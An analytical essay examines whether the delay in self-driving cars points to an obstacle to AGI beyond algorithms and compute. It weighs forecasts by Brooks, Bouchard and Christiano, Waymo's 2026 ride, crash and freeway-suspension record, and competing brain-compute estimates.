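# Does the difficulty of self-driving point to a separate obstacle to AGI, or is it explained by algorithms and compute?

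## The argument from driving to AGI timelines

A self-driving car uses sensors, software and an onboard computer to do the work of a human driver. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) vary, but here it means a hypothetical AI that can do nearly all valuable human work. An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the date when such an AI becomes possible. For example, a forecaster might put the chance at 10 per cent before 2030 and 50 per cent before 2045.

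Some people who expect AGI to arrive late cite self-driving cars as evidence. In its simplest form, their argument is that driving is easier than general intelligence, since most adults learn to drive and it uses only a small part of what they can do. Yet automating driving took much longer than many of the companies involved had promised. They conclude that AGI, which has to cover driving and much more, will also take much longer than its builders promise.

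Writers who make the argument have meant different things by that "so".

### Brooks's lower bound

In May 2019 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that AGI must be at least as far off as self-driving cars, which a strong proponent had put decades away. A machine with human-level abilities could certainly drive a car, he reasoned, so the ability to drive is a lower bound on human-level intelligence, and in his view a very low one. The proponent was Chris Urmson, who had led the Google self-driving project that became Waymo. Urmson had once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence. By 2019, as head of the start-up Aurora, he expected the cars to join the roads slowly, over 30 to 50 years.

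The AGI forecasts of the day looked wildly optimistic by that measure. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37 per cent of survey respondents expected it within five to ten years, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil was holding to 2029. A survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, came out around 2050, which is only the near end of Urmson's range. (Brooks's own answer to a similar survey had been the year 2200, and he later wished he had said 2300.)

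Replying to readers, Brooks spelled out the form of the argument: A is a superset of B, B will take 30 to 50 years, therefore A will take at least as long. The logic is hard to fault if AGI includes driving by definition. But it only shows that two forecasts conflict, not which one is wrong. Someone confident of AGI by 2030 must also expect a machine that can drive anywhere by then, and may conclude that Urmson's forecast was wrong. Once machines drive as well as people, the argument no longer limits how soon AGI could arrive.

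The meaning of Urmson's figure is also in some doubt. One reader quoted other interviews in which Urmson forecast small deployments within five years and a phase-in over the following 30 to 50. On that reading, the figure describes how long society takes to replace its cars, not when a machine can first drive as well as a person. Brooks answered that Urmson meant full automation on any road, with early deployments in limited areas along the way. The disagreement matters because the lower bound applies only to ability, and replacing a national fleet could take decades even with perfect software.

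### Which kind of driving

The standard classification of driving automation is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines six levels, from 0 to 5. The top two are relevant here. A Level 4 system does all of the driving and brings the car to a safe state by itself if something fails, but only within conditions its maker has specified, such as certain streets, speeds or weather. A Level 5 system has no such limits and can drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human reasonably could, though it may still pull over when a sensible person would, as in a white-out snowstorm. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 4 as working "within limited service areas" and Level 5 as working "under all conditions and on all roadways".

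From here on, "driverless service" means a Level 4 service, which gives rides with no human in the driving seat, but only within a defined area and set of conditions.

Level 4 is a very wide category. SAE International notes that people movers and airport shuttles on enclosed courses have fitted it for decades, so a forecaster learns little from the news that a company "has reached Level 4" without knowing where and under what conditions its vehicles drive. Brooks proposed a stricter test in 2019, which requires vehicles to take paying members of the public to destinations they choose, on ordinary streets full of human drivers, without a safety driver. By his account, every deployment on public roads worldwide still had a safety driver at the time.

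That test requires a driverless service in an ordinary city. His lower bound requires more, since an AGI with human driving skill could presumably drive in a town it had never seen. The arrival of driverless taxis therefore undercuts an argument based on their absence, but not one based on the absence of Level 5.

### Bouchard's versions

In *If AGI is imminent, why can’t I hail a robotaxi?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow Bouchard (2023) asked how likely it is that nobody would have solved Level 5 self-driving by 2023 in a world that gets AGI by 2030 or 2035. Her intuition was that driving should be a relatively easy problem, which AI would solve fairly early in its progress from video games to everything else.

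She also listed six ways the intuition could be wrong and rated how plausible each was. She found it highly plausible that driving is close to an AGI-level problem. She rated as most plausible the objection that a car can carry only a limited computer, though she wondered why Tesla did not put many extra processors in the trunk to see whether that worked. She found a shortage of training data much less plausible as an explanation, because she considered Tesla a clear counterexample.

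Steven Byrnes replied that 2035 was then twelve years away, and that twelve years earlier AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped to start the deep-learning boom, had not yet appeared. A whole subfield can grow from almost nothing in that time. He was arguing against confident scepticism, and said that he was not arguing for AGI by 2035. Chris Leong replied that anyone familiar with generative AI already knew that it was very unreliable, so the state of self-driving should not change their forecast much further.

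Two years later Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1 per cent. She uses self-driving cars differently, as evidence about forecasters and only indirectly about the technology. She cites the executives and engineers who predicted widespread autonomous vehicles long ago, alongside Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would automate all radiology jobs by 2021, as reasons to distrust confident people in the field. But a missed deadline doesn't show how large the miss was. Another of her examples is the prediction by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI would write 90 per cent of code by September 2025 at the latest. It failed, but Anthropic (June 2026), in *When AI builds itself*, reported that its Claude models wrote over 80 per cent of the company's own merged code in May 2026. This is one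 company's figure about itself, so it doesn't vindicate a prediction about code in general, but it does suggest that the miss was much smaller than the radiology one.

Bouchard also sets a demanding standard for AGI. It must learn from as few examples as humans do and match them in reliability, in adapting to new problems and in producing new ideas. This definition probably explains some of the difference between her forecast and more optimistic ones.

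*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (Bouchard, 2025) lists six problems to solve before AGI, including data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Driving requires all three. Bouchard presents them as problems in fundamental AI research, meaning that the right methods are missing. If she is correct, the same missing methods are delaying both self-driving cars and AGI, and the difficulty of self-driving is not evidence of a separate obstacle.

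### Three inputs, and what would count as a fourth

Whether there is a further obstacle depends on what the familiar ones already cover. A trained AI system has three inputs.

Algorithms are the methods a system uses to learn and act. In driving, one method is to train a neural network to copy human drivers in recorded traffic. A better algorithm might learn what a firefighter's wave means from a handful of examples instead of thousands.

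Data are the experience the system learns from, including recordings of human driving, test miles and simulated traffic. There is plenty of data on ordinary motorway driving, but there are also many unusual situations, such as a fire hose lying across the road or a police officer directing cars through a red light, and few recordings of each.

Compute is the calculation available to a system, and self-driving cars use two kinds. Training compute is the total calculation used to build the model in a data centre before deployment. On-board compute is the calculation the car's computer can do each second while driving. A company can rent more training compute, but the on-board computer has to fit inside the vehicle, stay within its power and cost limits, and make decisions in time to respond to a pedestrian approaching the kerb.

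A separate bottleneck is an obstacle that would still delay AGI if algorithms and compute were both good enough. Scarce data is hard to classify this way. A shortage of recordings would not much hinder a learner that needed as little practice as a person, so much of the apparent data shortage may come from weak algorithms. Scarce data would be a separate bottleneck only if even an excellent learner had to wait for experience that can't be gathered any faster.

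### What the delay would have to show

An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when the hypothesis is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second, and multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds. If a rival hypothesis makes the observation equally probable, the observation doesn't favor either hypothesis over the other.

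How much the delay in self-driving should raise a forecaster's probability of a separate bottleneck depends on how likely she thinks the delay was without one. In an example with invented numbers, she starts with a 20 per cent probability that the bottleneck exists, or odds of 1 to 4, and thinks a long delay was 90 per cent likely if it does. If she thinks the same delay was 30 per cent likely without the bottleneck, the likelihood ratio is 3, her odds become 3 to 4, and her probability rises to 43 per cent. If she instead puts that figure at 75 per cent, because weak algorithms and small on-board computers would probably have delayed the cars anyway, the ratio is 1.2 and her probability rises only to 23 per cent. At 90 per cent, the ratio would be 1 and the delay would not change her probability at all.

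In 2023, Bouchard asked how likely it was that driving would still be unsolved if AGI arrives by 2035. The likelihood ratio compares that probability with the probability that driving would still be unsolved if AGI arrives later. If driving was likely to be unsolved in 2023 either way, as Byrnes's reply suggests, the ratio is close to 1.

That ratio bears on whether the delay is evidence about AGI at all, which is the easier of two questions. For some people it very likely is. Someone who in 2015 expected driverless taxis everywhere by 2020 has learned that the algorithms of the time were weaker than they seemed, and should probably expect AGI later as a result, even if there is no separate bottleneck. A forecast with several parts depends on the harder question of whether the delay raises the probability of an obstacle beyond algorithms and compute. A forecaster who treats a yes to the first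 question as a yes to the second will lower two probabilities because of one observation. Paul Christiano raised this objection, that the same evidence is counted twice, to a 2023 forecast by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, which multiplies together the chances of successive steps toward AGI.

One possible separate obstacle is slow learning from real-world experience. A program can play Go against itself at enormous speed, but a car encounters real black ice only on icy roads, where its mistakes can cause crashes. Simulation helps to the extent that the simulator is accurate. If a large share of human work also requires slow real-world practice, and better algorithms would not remove the need for so much of it, AGI would be delayed until systems had enough practice.

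Reliability is another possible obstacle. A car that handles 99 situations in 100 makes an impressive demonstration but is far too unreliable to use as a taxi, and the remaining failures may take longer to remove than all the earlier ones. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving AI, has made a similar argument. This obstacle may not be separate from algorithms, though, since a good enough algorithm would presumably be reliable.

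Proving safety is a separate problem, because a car might already be safe enough before anyone can show it. Serious crashes are rare per mile even for human drivers, so demonstrating a lower rate takes a very large number of miles. Regulators and city governments must then permit the car to operate. Waiting for permission can keep a capable car off the road for years, but it delays the car's use, not its ability. It could therefore delay AGI only if a forecaster dates AGI by the work people allow AI to do, rather than the work AI is able to do.

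## What the driving record shows by the end of 2026

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires a precise observation, and "self-driving is hard" can mean at least four different things. By the end of 2026, companies had missed the dates they had announced. The cars had also come later than some, but not all, informed outsiders expected. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in parts of many cities. No company yet offered a car that could drive itself wherever a person could. These four facts are not equally surprising, and they don't all support the same answer.

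### Late against public promises

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) collects 31 dated predictions about self-driving cars, made between 1940 and 2023. It grades 27 as overoptimistic and the other four as unknown, because their dates had not yet passed.

| Predictions made in | Number | Years until the predicted date | Graded overoptimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
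| 1940–1973 | 5 | 15–20 | 5 |
| 2010–2014 | 7 | 3–15 | 5 |
| 2015–2016 | 10 | 2–15 | 9 |
| 2017–2023 | 9 | 0–4 | 8 |

The early forecasters allowed much more time than the carmakers and technology companies did half a century later. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, named 1985. In 2016, Volkswagen and the chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu both named 2019, and the heads of Ford, BMW and Lyft named 2021. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, made eight of the 31 predictions, including one every year from 2017 to 2023.

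The grades depend on what each speaker predicted. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take some of the predictions to mean cars that are widespread or on sale, and they acknowledge that pilot taxi services would make a few of them true on a looser reading. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*, so anyone who predicted only that such a service would exist somewhere by 2020 was right.

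The same ambiguity affects a forecast that Allyn-Feuer counts in his favour. He wrote in 2016 that Level 4 cars would not be commercial, or close to it, by 2021, because of the long tail of unusual situations. The forecast was right if "commercial" means a business of some size, but wrong if it means any paid service.

A list of this kind also leaves out people who were right to be doubtful, such as any engineer who said 2035 or refused to name a year. The 1973 entry, for example, gives the view of only 25 per cent of the AI experts in a survey, and the others presumably expected the cars later or not at all. The list is therefore good evidence that confident public promises failed, but it is not a reliable guide to what informed people believed.

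Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also looked at investors, because they thought investors and the companies themselves were as well placed as anyone to predict success. Uber had given up its self-driving programme in 2020 and Lyft in 2021, Argo AI had shut down in 2022, and Waymo had raised outside money at a valuation of only $30 billion. That evidence has since reversed for Waymo, the market leader, which had raised another $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion by February 2026, according to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026). Investors can be wrong in either direction, but anyone who lowered a forecast because investors left in 2022 should raise it somewhat now that they have returned.

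### Late against informed forecasts

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) wrote on the forum LessWrong that he had lost about a dozen bets on self-driving cars. Early in 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He put the probability at 60 per cent in April 2016, between 50 and 60 per cent in mid-2017, and below 50 per cent by 2018. When the deadline came, he thought that only Phoenix clearly met his standard.

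He found it easy to place the bets because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. Most people he asked in technology and academia thought 50 per cent too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars told him it seemed crazy. He therefore rejects the common story that the whole field was wildly optimistic. He thinks the evidence for it consists of company valuations, vague headlines and Elon Musk. He points out that a high valuation can make sense even when success is fairly unlikely, if the potential profit is large enough.

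How surprising the delay was depends on how likely a person had thought it beforehand. Christiano had given it a 40 per cent chance, so it was a mild surprise. An insider who had given it a 90 per cent chance (an invented figure) would have learned almost nothing from it. Someone who believed the carmakers' announcements and had given a delay only a 5 per cent chance should have changed her mind a good deal, both about driving and about how far to trust them.

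These three people saw the same driving record, but if each now says that self-driving "took longer than expected", they are reporting very different amounts of evidence.

Looking back, Christiano thought he should have said 30 to 40 per cent in 2016. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and ten cities was a demanding target. But he also thought 10 per cent would have been about as unreasonable as 60, since the exact date depended on regulation, the pandemic and other things that could have gone differently. His estimate of 30 to 40 per cent is probably the most useful baseline available, although he made it after he knew the outcome.

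Christiano's account is limited evidence about the experts because he spoke to only a handful of people and was recalling conversations from years before. Some informed people who weren't selling cars were optimistic in public. For example, the standing committee of Stanford's AI100 project, a long-running academic study of AI, appears in the table of predictions with a date of 2020. Informed opinion in 2016 was probably more divided than either Christiano's contacts or the table suggests.

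### Ten cities, three years on

In July 2023, Christiano made a new forecast when a reader asked about the next five years. His median was two and a half years, or January 2026, for ten of the 50 largest US cities to have self-driving cars that the public could hail. He had changed the number from two years within a minute of posting, and told readers to take this as a sign of how stable the estimate was.

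On 24 February 2026, Waymo expanded from six metropolitan areas to ten, adding Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Miami, Atlanta and Austin. Orlando is not one of the 50 largest cities, but San Jose is, and Waymo had announced in November 2025 that its Bay Area service would extend into part of San Jose (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). If San Jose is counted instead of Orlando, Waymo reached its tenth city about a month after Christiano's median.

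However, the four new services began with invited riders only, which is not quite what "a member of the public can hail" suggests. Readers of Christiano's post disagreed about this in 2023, when Cruise, then a rival to Waymo, was running services with waiting lists in several cities. If a service counts only once it is open to everyone, the date is later. Waymo opened to everyone in Miami in April 2026, according to WSVN's *Waymo opens driverless rides to everyone in Miami, adds highway access* (2026), and in Dallas on 4 August. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports the same for San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October. If San Jose counts, that makes at least ten large cities by mid-October, nine months after the median.

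Either date is a good result for a forecast made so quickly, since a median leaves a 50 per cent chance of a later date. Christiano also forecast that a harder version, in which the service must cover more than half of the commutes in each city, would take three and a half years, to January 2027. Waymo is unlikely to have met that condition in ten cities by then. In Houston, for example, it started with about 25 square miles inside the inner ring road, according to KERA News' *Waymo expands ride-hailing services to Dallas, Houston* (2026).

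Self-driving cars took about ten years from April 2016 to reach ten cities, while Christiano had thought it more likely than not that they would take a little over seven. Nearly all of that miss was visible by 2023. Deployment since then has roughly matched the pace he expected after accounting for the miss, so a forecaster who lowered her expectations in 2023 has little reason to lower them again just because the cars didn't reach ten cities until 2026.

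### What driverless taxis do now

By early December 2026 Waymo operated in 15 US markets and gave more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to Infobae's *Waymo permitirá que adolescentes de 13 a 17 años viajen solos* (2026). Published counts of its markets differ slightly. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 on 2 September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa joined. Las Vegas followed later that month.

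This easily passes the test that Brooks set in 2019 for a taxi service without safety drivers, but it falls short of Waymo's latest promise. In February 2026, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said Waymo was on track for over one million rides a week by the end of the year (SVDaily, *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities*, 2026). "More than 500,000" is a minimum, so the true figure may be higher, but Waymo looks unlikely to double it within a month.

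The most detailed figures come from filings with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that regulate driverless taxis there. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, took the following from them:

- Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was its busiest month in the state and 50 per cent above September 2025.
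- Growth within the year was slower. The September rate was only about 8 per cent above the weekly peak in April, and the third quarter as a whole had 3 per cent fewer rides than the second.
- The cars covered 33.3 million miles in the third quarter, and nearly half of those miles had no rider aboard.

Americans drive about three trillion miles a year. Waymo added 50 million miles nationally to its published safety record in the second quarter of 2026, so at that pace its cars drive about one mile for every 15,000 that people drive.

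A paper from the California State Assembly reports that 36 companies have a permit to test self-driving cars in the state with a driver aboard, down from a high of 58, that six have a permit to test without one, and that only Waymo has a permit to deploy. Cruise had a deployment permit but lost it. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide run paid robotaxi services outside the United States, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*. Since more than one company has managed to run a robotaxi service, Waymo's success is less likely to depend on something no other company could copy.

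Tesla has driven far fewer driverless miles than Waymo, despite Musk's many predictions. Compton (2026), in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*, reported that on a July 2026 investor call Tesla's head of AI claimed more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Waymo's total at about the same time was roughly 700 times as large.

The Tesla claim is also weaker than it sounds, because the company chose the word "notable" and the distance is short. Human drivers in the areas where Waymo operates have about four crashes per million miles serious enough to report to the police. At that rate, an ordinary driver would have about a one-in-five chance of covering 380,000 miles without any, so Tesla's record is consistent with an average car as well as a very safe one.

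### Crash rates against human drivers

The best independent comparison is a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The IIHS compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places and years.

Comparing robotaxi crashes fairly with those of human drivers is difficult because robotaxi companies must report minor contacts that an ordinary driver would never mention to the police. For an IIHS study, researchers therefore read the federal crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported. Only 22 per cent of 736 reports involving automated vehicles met that standard, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*.

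On that basis Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes overall and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. Its crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and in Austin it was 4 per cent higher, on a small sample.

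Waymo's own analysis covers more miles and reaches a similar result. Waymo claims that over 271 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or worse. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports these figures along with several objections. Some critics think that a comparison with all human drivers, including inattentive ones and those in old cars, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that such totals can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents.

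Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, covers places where it almost never snows, and does not adjust for the time of day. The IIHS data end in 2024, before Waymo sold freeway rides.

Within those limits, the two studies make it likely that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do on the city streets where the cars operate. The evidence on deaths is weaker, because deaths are rare and the cars haven't yet driven enough miles. The cars no longer lag behind human drivers in reliability on ordinary city streets, which looked like the main unsolved problem a few years ago.

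### The freeway suspension

Freeway driving has gone much less well. Waymo began selling driverless freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix on 12 November 2025, and later added Miami and Austin. Just before the launch, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

In April and May 2026, Waymo's software had difficulty with roadworks, repeatedly failing to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in May, recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, and began restoring the rides at the end of July.

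On 5 November three driverless Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses the cars, barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) quotes the agency as calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept driving into zones where people were working. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five markets where it offered them. It said that the Route 101 encounters had caused no injuries or collisions, and it continued to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

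The restriction lasts until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the fault. The DMV noted that the November incidents came after Waymo had made corrections for the May ones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Waymo's cars also failed in other ways during those twelve months. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 after several drove past school buses with their stop arms out, and it paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets. In June CNN counted hundreds of cases in which robotaxis had allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres, such as running red lights or driving into crime scenes. Waymo called these largely isolated. Attentive human drivers seldom make such mistakes, yet Waymo's cars crash less than humans overall, so a low crash rate can coexist with a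 persistent weakness in unusual situations.

### Boundaries, remote help and maps

Each of these limits the claim that driving is solved.

Waymo sets the boundary of its service, so it can exclude a street, a town or a kind of weather that its cars handle badly. A human taxi driver has much less freedom to do so. A low crash rate inside the boundary therefore doesn't show how safely the cars would drive outside it.

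However, Waymo's service areas are growing quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that this expansion happened within a single week in October. Waymo also opened four metropolitan areas on one day in February, which it could hardly have done if every new place needed years of separate engineering. The limits of a service area don't always reflect what the cars can do, because expansion can also depend on regulatory approval. According to Waymo's filing, the DMV approved a larger Californian area on 21 November 2025, but the company also needed approval from the CPUC, which came only on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, 2026).

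Remote help matters more for the comparison with AGI. According to Hubbard's figures, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026. That is about four times for every 100 rides, or once every 206 miles. At that rate, a person who drove 850,000 miles, the lifetime average Waymo uses, would call for help about 4,100 times.

In some of these stops, the car may have requested help out of caution when it could have managed alone, and many stops presumably happened with nobody aboard. But stops per mile did not fall between the second quarter and the third, even though collisions per mile did. The service is still driverless from a passenger's point of view. Whether software can match a human driver, however, depends on the software alone, and the published crash rates measure the software together with the people who help it.

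Detailed maps have a similar effect. A car with a map of the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights has less to work out for itself, but someone must survey each area first and keep the map up to date. Where roadworks have changed the road layout, the map is wrong and the car has to rely on its sensors. People rely on what they see every day when driving on unfamiliar roads, and a Level 5 car would have to do the same.

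### The observation

Self-driving cars arrived years after the dates that most companies announced, and about three years after a deadline that a reasonable outsider in 2016 might have given a 30 to 40 per cent chance of being met. At the end of 2026, one US company gives more than 500,000 paid driverless rides a week in parts of 15 metropolitan areas, and its cars probably crash less often than human drivers on the city streets it has chosen. The cars still need remote help about once every 200 miles in California, and the company had to withdraw them from freeways after a year of service there because they kept entering construction zones. No company offers a car that can drive wherever a person can.

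## Does too little computing power explain the delay?

Software that drives well might be possible but too large for the computer in a car. If that was the main problem, the delay provides hardly any evidence about AGI, which could run in data centres with far more power and space. How much of the delay this explains depends on how much computing power driving needs, and estimates based on the human brain differ by a factor of a million or more.

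### Why the computer in a car is small

A car at 30 miles an hour travels more than four feet in a tenth of a second, so its computer has to turn sensor readings into steering and braking many times a second. A larger neural network generally takes longer to make each decision, and a car in traffic can't wait half a minute for a better answer, as a chatbot user can. The car also can't safely leave these decisions to a data centre, because nothing would be controlling it if the connection dropped.

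Power also limits how much computing a car can do. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made a rough calculation for a Tesla Model 3. He took the chip's power draw as 36 watts and assumed that the car's 55 kilowatt-hour battery would last about ten hours at an average of 30 miles an hour. In that time the chip would use 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or about two-thirds of 1 per cent of the energy. Ten times as much computing would cut the range by about 6 per cent. He thought a hundred times as much would cripple the car, and on his figures it would cut the range by about 40 per cent.

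The price of extra chips might matter more than their power consumption. Kokotajlo guessed that a chip cost $5,000, in which case using ten times as many would add $45,000 to the price of the car. He still wondered whether Tesla was making a mistake, since ten times the computing power might have made its cars much more reliable while reducing their range by 6 per cent. Bouchard raised the same puzzle by asking about filling the trunk with processors.

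Published specifications allow a rough check. Tesla's Hardware 3, the computer it fitted from 2019, performs 144 trillion operations per second (about 1.4e14, where 1e14 is a 1 followed by 14 zeros), according to techAU's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite for HW3 owners is rolling out now* (2026). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, delivers about 1e15 useful operations per second, draws 700 watts and cost $30,000 to $40,000 in 2023. On Kokotajlo's assumptions, one H100 would reduce the Model 3's range by about 11 per cent, not counting the power needed for cooling. Ten H100s, which would provide about 1e16 operations per second, would draw more power than the whole car uses at 30 miles an hour.

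A company willing to pay could therefore have put about 1e15 operations per second of computing power in a car in 2023. The expense would have been easier to justify in a taxi, which earns fares all day, than in a family car. A system that needed 1e16 or more would have been impractical in either.

These counts are only loosely comparable. Researchers usually measure computing power in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). These operations are additions and multiplications of numbers in a format like scientific notation. Tesla's figure probably counts simpler operations on rounded numbers. A chip can perform more operations per second if it rounds its numbers to fewer digits, and manufacturers often advertise the higher rate. The H100 reaches 4e15 operations per second, four times the useful rate, only with heavily rounded numbers and a network containing many zeros that it can skip.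 An error of this size matters little if the shortfall is 100,000 times, but it could change the answer if the shortfall is only threefold.

Processors are also limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can fetch the network's numbers from memory. A processor can't use the numbers until they arrive, so a chip with too little bandwidth spends much of its time waiting, however fast its arithmetic is.

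Finally, a car keeps its computer for years, and refitting millions of cars is far harder than moving software to newer chips in a data centre. Tesla told Hardware 3 buyers that their cars had everything needed for self-driving, and charged some of them up to $15,000 for the software. In April 2026 Musk said that about 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras before they could drive unsupervised, as Quartz (2026) reported. Three months later he offered several possible remedies but committed to none, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026).

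### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano used the computing power of car computers to test whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could consistently treat the delay in self-driving as evidence against AGI by 2043. Part of their case is that AGI would need an enormous amount of computing power. They estimate that the human brain performs 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s, and they doubt that AI will soon do the same work with much less.

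He calculated that their figures implied less than a 15 per cent chance of matching the brain by 2043 with 1e17 FLOP/s. They gave a 60 per cent chance that someone would find the algorithms and, as he read them, a 20 per cent chance that AGI would need only a thousandth of 1e20 FLOP/s. Multiplying these gives 12 per cent.

Driving uses perception, prediction, planning and control, all of which human brains have evolved to do well. Christiano argued that if driving takes a tenth of a brain, then computing power of 1e17 for the whole brain corresponds to 1e16 for driving. Existing cars had about 1e14, a hundredth of that. People who doubt that 1e17 will be enough for AGI even by 2043 should therefore have been "pretty much shocked" to see a car drive well in 2023 with so little. Since they already expected such cars to fail, the failure gives them very little evidence about other obstacles.

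Christiano was pointing out a conflict between two of their beliefs, not claiming that driving needs 1e16. He put the chance of human-level self-driving within ten years at about 80 per cent.

### Two estimates of the brain

The size of the shortfall depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, reached a much lower estimate after consulting more than 30 experts. The brain has about 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and he thought each neuron most plausibly fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 1e13 to 1e15 signals across synapses each second, or 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s if each signal takes 1 to 100 operations. He thought it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, given the right software, and saw a less than 10 per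 cent chance that more than 1e21 is needed.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from similar figures and multiply them by about 100,000. A factor of 1,000 comes from a study in which it took about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron. The remaining factor of 100 comes from their view that a neuron computes whether to fire about 100 times a second, even if it fires only once. Carlsmith had treated the same study as a reason the true figure might lie above his range, but on balance he found the reasons to go lower more convincing.

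The two estimates also measure slightly different things. Carlsmith estimated how much computing would be enough to do the brain's tasks, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated how much the brain itself performs, which might be more than a machine would need for the same tasks.

If driving takes a tenth of a brain, the estimates compare with a 1e14 car computer as follows:

| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Needed for driving | The car's computer is |
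|---|---|---|
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 1e20–1e21 | 1e19–1e20 | 100,000 to 1 million times too small |
| Christiano's test figure, 1e17 | 1e16 | 100 times too small |
| Carlsmith's central figure, 1e15 | 1e14 | about large enough |
| Carlsmith's low figure, 1e13 | 1e12 | 100 times larger than necessary |

The fraction of the brain used for driving is also a guess. Christiano later said he would claim only that it is more than 1 per cent. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex alone has 1 to 10 per cent of the brain's neurons, so 1 per cent seems a reasonable lower figure for a task that depends heavily on sight. Using 1 per cent makes each requirement ten times smaller, but on the highest estimate the car would still need at least 10,000 times as much computing power as it has.

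On that high estimate, too little computing power explains the delay completely. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a 2019 Tesla had roughly enough computing power to run a good driving program, so most of the delay must have another cause, such as not having that program. A forecaster can believe either estimate, but she can't use the high one to argue that AGI will be expensive and then treat the delay as further evidence that the algorithms for AGI are missing. If the high estimate is right, the cars would have failed even with excellent algorithms.

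Ants raise a similar problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an ant walks and finds its way with only 250,000 neurons, while robots still struggle to walk, and they conclude that something is missing from the algorithms. But their estimate for the human brain, divided among its roughly 1e11 neurons, comes to at least 1e9 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, an ant's brain would perform at least 2.5e14 FLOP/s, which is more than Tesla's Hardware 3 is rated for. Ant neurons may be much simpler than human ones, which would lower the figure. Without a correction like that, a small robot would be short of computing power as well as algorithms.

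### Sanders's replies

Sanders called the argument excellent and said that perhaps he and Allyn-Feuer should update on it, though he felt resistant. He mainly replied that the brain estimate is only the middle of a wide range. Their forecast divides the possible computing needs of AGI into ten steps, from 1e16 or less to 1e25 or more, and gives each a 10 per cent chance. If driving takes 1 per cent of a brain, the same method gives a range from 1e14 to 1e23, with about a 10 per cent chance that 1e14 is enough.

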